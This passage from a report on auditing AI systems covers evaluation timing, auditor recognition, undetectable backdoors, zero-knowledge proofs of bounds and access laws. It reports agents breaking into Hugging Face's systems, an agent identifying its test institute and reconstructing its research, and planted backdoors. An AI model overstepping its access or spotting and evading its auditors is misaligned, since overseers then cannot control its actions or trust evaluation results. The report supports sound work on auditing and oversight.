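Audits just before release can also come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that developers may use a model internally long before they release it. It cites an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research, which itself evaluates AI models, says testing the final version could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development.

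### When the system recognises the auditor

A deployed system's output can depend on the user's account, network address and the time of day as well as the text of the query, so all of these are part of the input. An auditor who always uses the same account tests only a small part of X, and the results don't apply to other users if the system treats them differently.

The provider might arrange this deliberately, or the model might react to signs that it is being tested. In April 2026, the AI Security Institute reported that an AI agent in an isolated test environment had identified the institute by name and reconstructed some of its research activities, despite initial countermeasures. A system can therefore recognise its auditor, but the finding does not show that the agent behaved differently as a result.

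*Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) studies a provider who falsifies answers to hide unfairness. Its method still works if each answer has less than a 50% chance of being false, whatever the earlier answers were. Such a condition helps because an auditor could repeat a question and take the majority answer. If each answer is false with probability 0.3, the majority of 21 answers is wrong only about 3% of the time. However, a provider who always falsifies the answer to a particular question violates the condition.

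Auditors can also use ordinary accounts. Cen and Alur mention that some third-party auditors don't notify the company they are examining. Using ordinary accounts prevents the company from recognising auditors by their account, but the company could still recognise unusual test questions.

### Proving a bound without revealing the weights

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a supplier can plant behaviour that no efficient auditor can detect by queries. In some settings, the auditor cannot detect it even from the weights, so access to the weights does not by itself certify a model. A sound upper bound computed from the weights still holds for a tampered model, because it covers every input. But where the weights do not reveal the planted behaviour, no efficient method can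 regularly prove that clean models are free of it, since such proofs would distinguish them from tampered ones.

An owner who wants to keep the weights secret could still prove a bound with a zero-knowledge proof. This is a cryptographic method for convincing others that a calculation is correct without revealing its secret inputs:

1. The owner publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the weights without revealing them.
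2. The owner computes U from the weights with a sound method, such as interval or linear bounds.
3. The owner produces a proof that this method, applied to the committed weights, gives U.
4. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights.

The proof makes the bound credible but not tighter. For the spike network described earlier, an owner could prove U = 10⁶ by interval propagation or U = 1 by splitting the interval. Neither proof would reveal where the spike is.

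Producing a zero-knowledge proof of a bound takes much more computation than calculating the bound. Goldwasser and colleagues make a similar point about proofs that a supplier has trained a model correctly. Interval bounds should take the least computation to prove, because they take the least to calculate. A branch-and-bound proof has to cover every piece of the divided problem, although it can leave out the search that led to the division. A zero-knowledge proof can't help if the model is too large for anyone to compute a useful bound.

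Users need assurance that the model they query has the committed weights, because otherwise the owner can prove a bound for one model and serve another. One solution is to attach a zero-knowledge proof to every answer, but this makes each query take far more computation. The bound also has to allow for rounding, because these proofs normally work with whole numbers, while most models run in floating-point arithmetic, where Murray's false certificates arose.

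A trusted auditor could replace the cryptography. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors run their analyses on the developer's servers without being able to copy the weights, or work in a secure room at the developer's offices. They compare this with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors to visit nuclear facilities. An auditor with this access could compute U and publish only the result, but users would have to trust the auditor instead of a proof.

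### What access auditors get

Laws that require audits don't necessarily give auditors the access needed to establish an upper bound. Under New York City's Local Law 144, in force since 2023, an independent auditor must check automated hiring tools for bias every year. Cen and Alur explain that the auditor must report selection rates and similar figures by sex and race or ethnicity, normally from records of past use. The law therefore requires rates on a stated distribution, and it doesn't specify how the auditor gets access to the tool.

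In the European Union, the Digital Services Act requires annual independent audits of very large online platforms and search engines. The AI Act requires either the provider or an outside body to assess high-risk systems. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI includes external evaluations. The paper reports that external evaluators often have only black-box access, and proposes three levels of access, from queries with minimal information to full access to the weights.

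California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents. According to Goyal and colleagues, the law's definition of these incidents is so narrow that the Hugging Face break-in did not have to be reported. In the only outside investigation, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, so they lacked the access that Cen and Alur consider the minimum. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report. Proposed federal legislation would require audits of frontier AI companies.

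Some developers have voluntarily offered more access. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

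OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements give them less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

This kind of access can help assessors learn which safeguards a company uses and what its own tests found, but it doesn't make a large language model's outputs any easier to bound.
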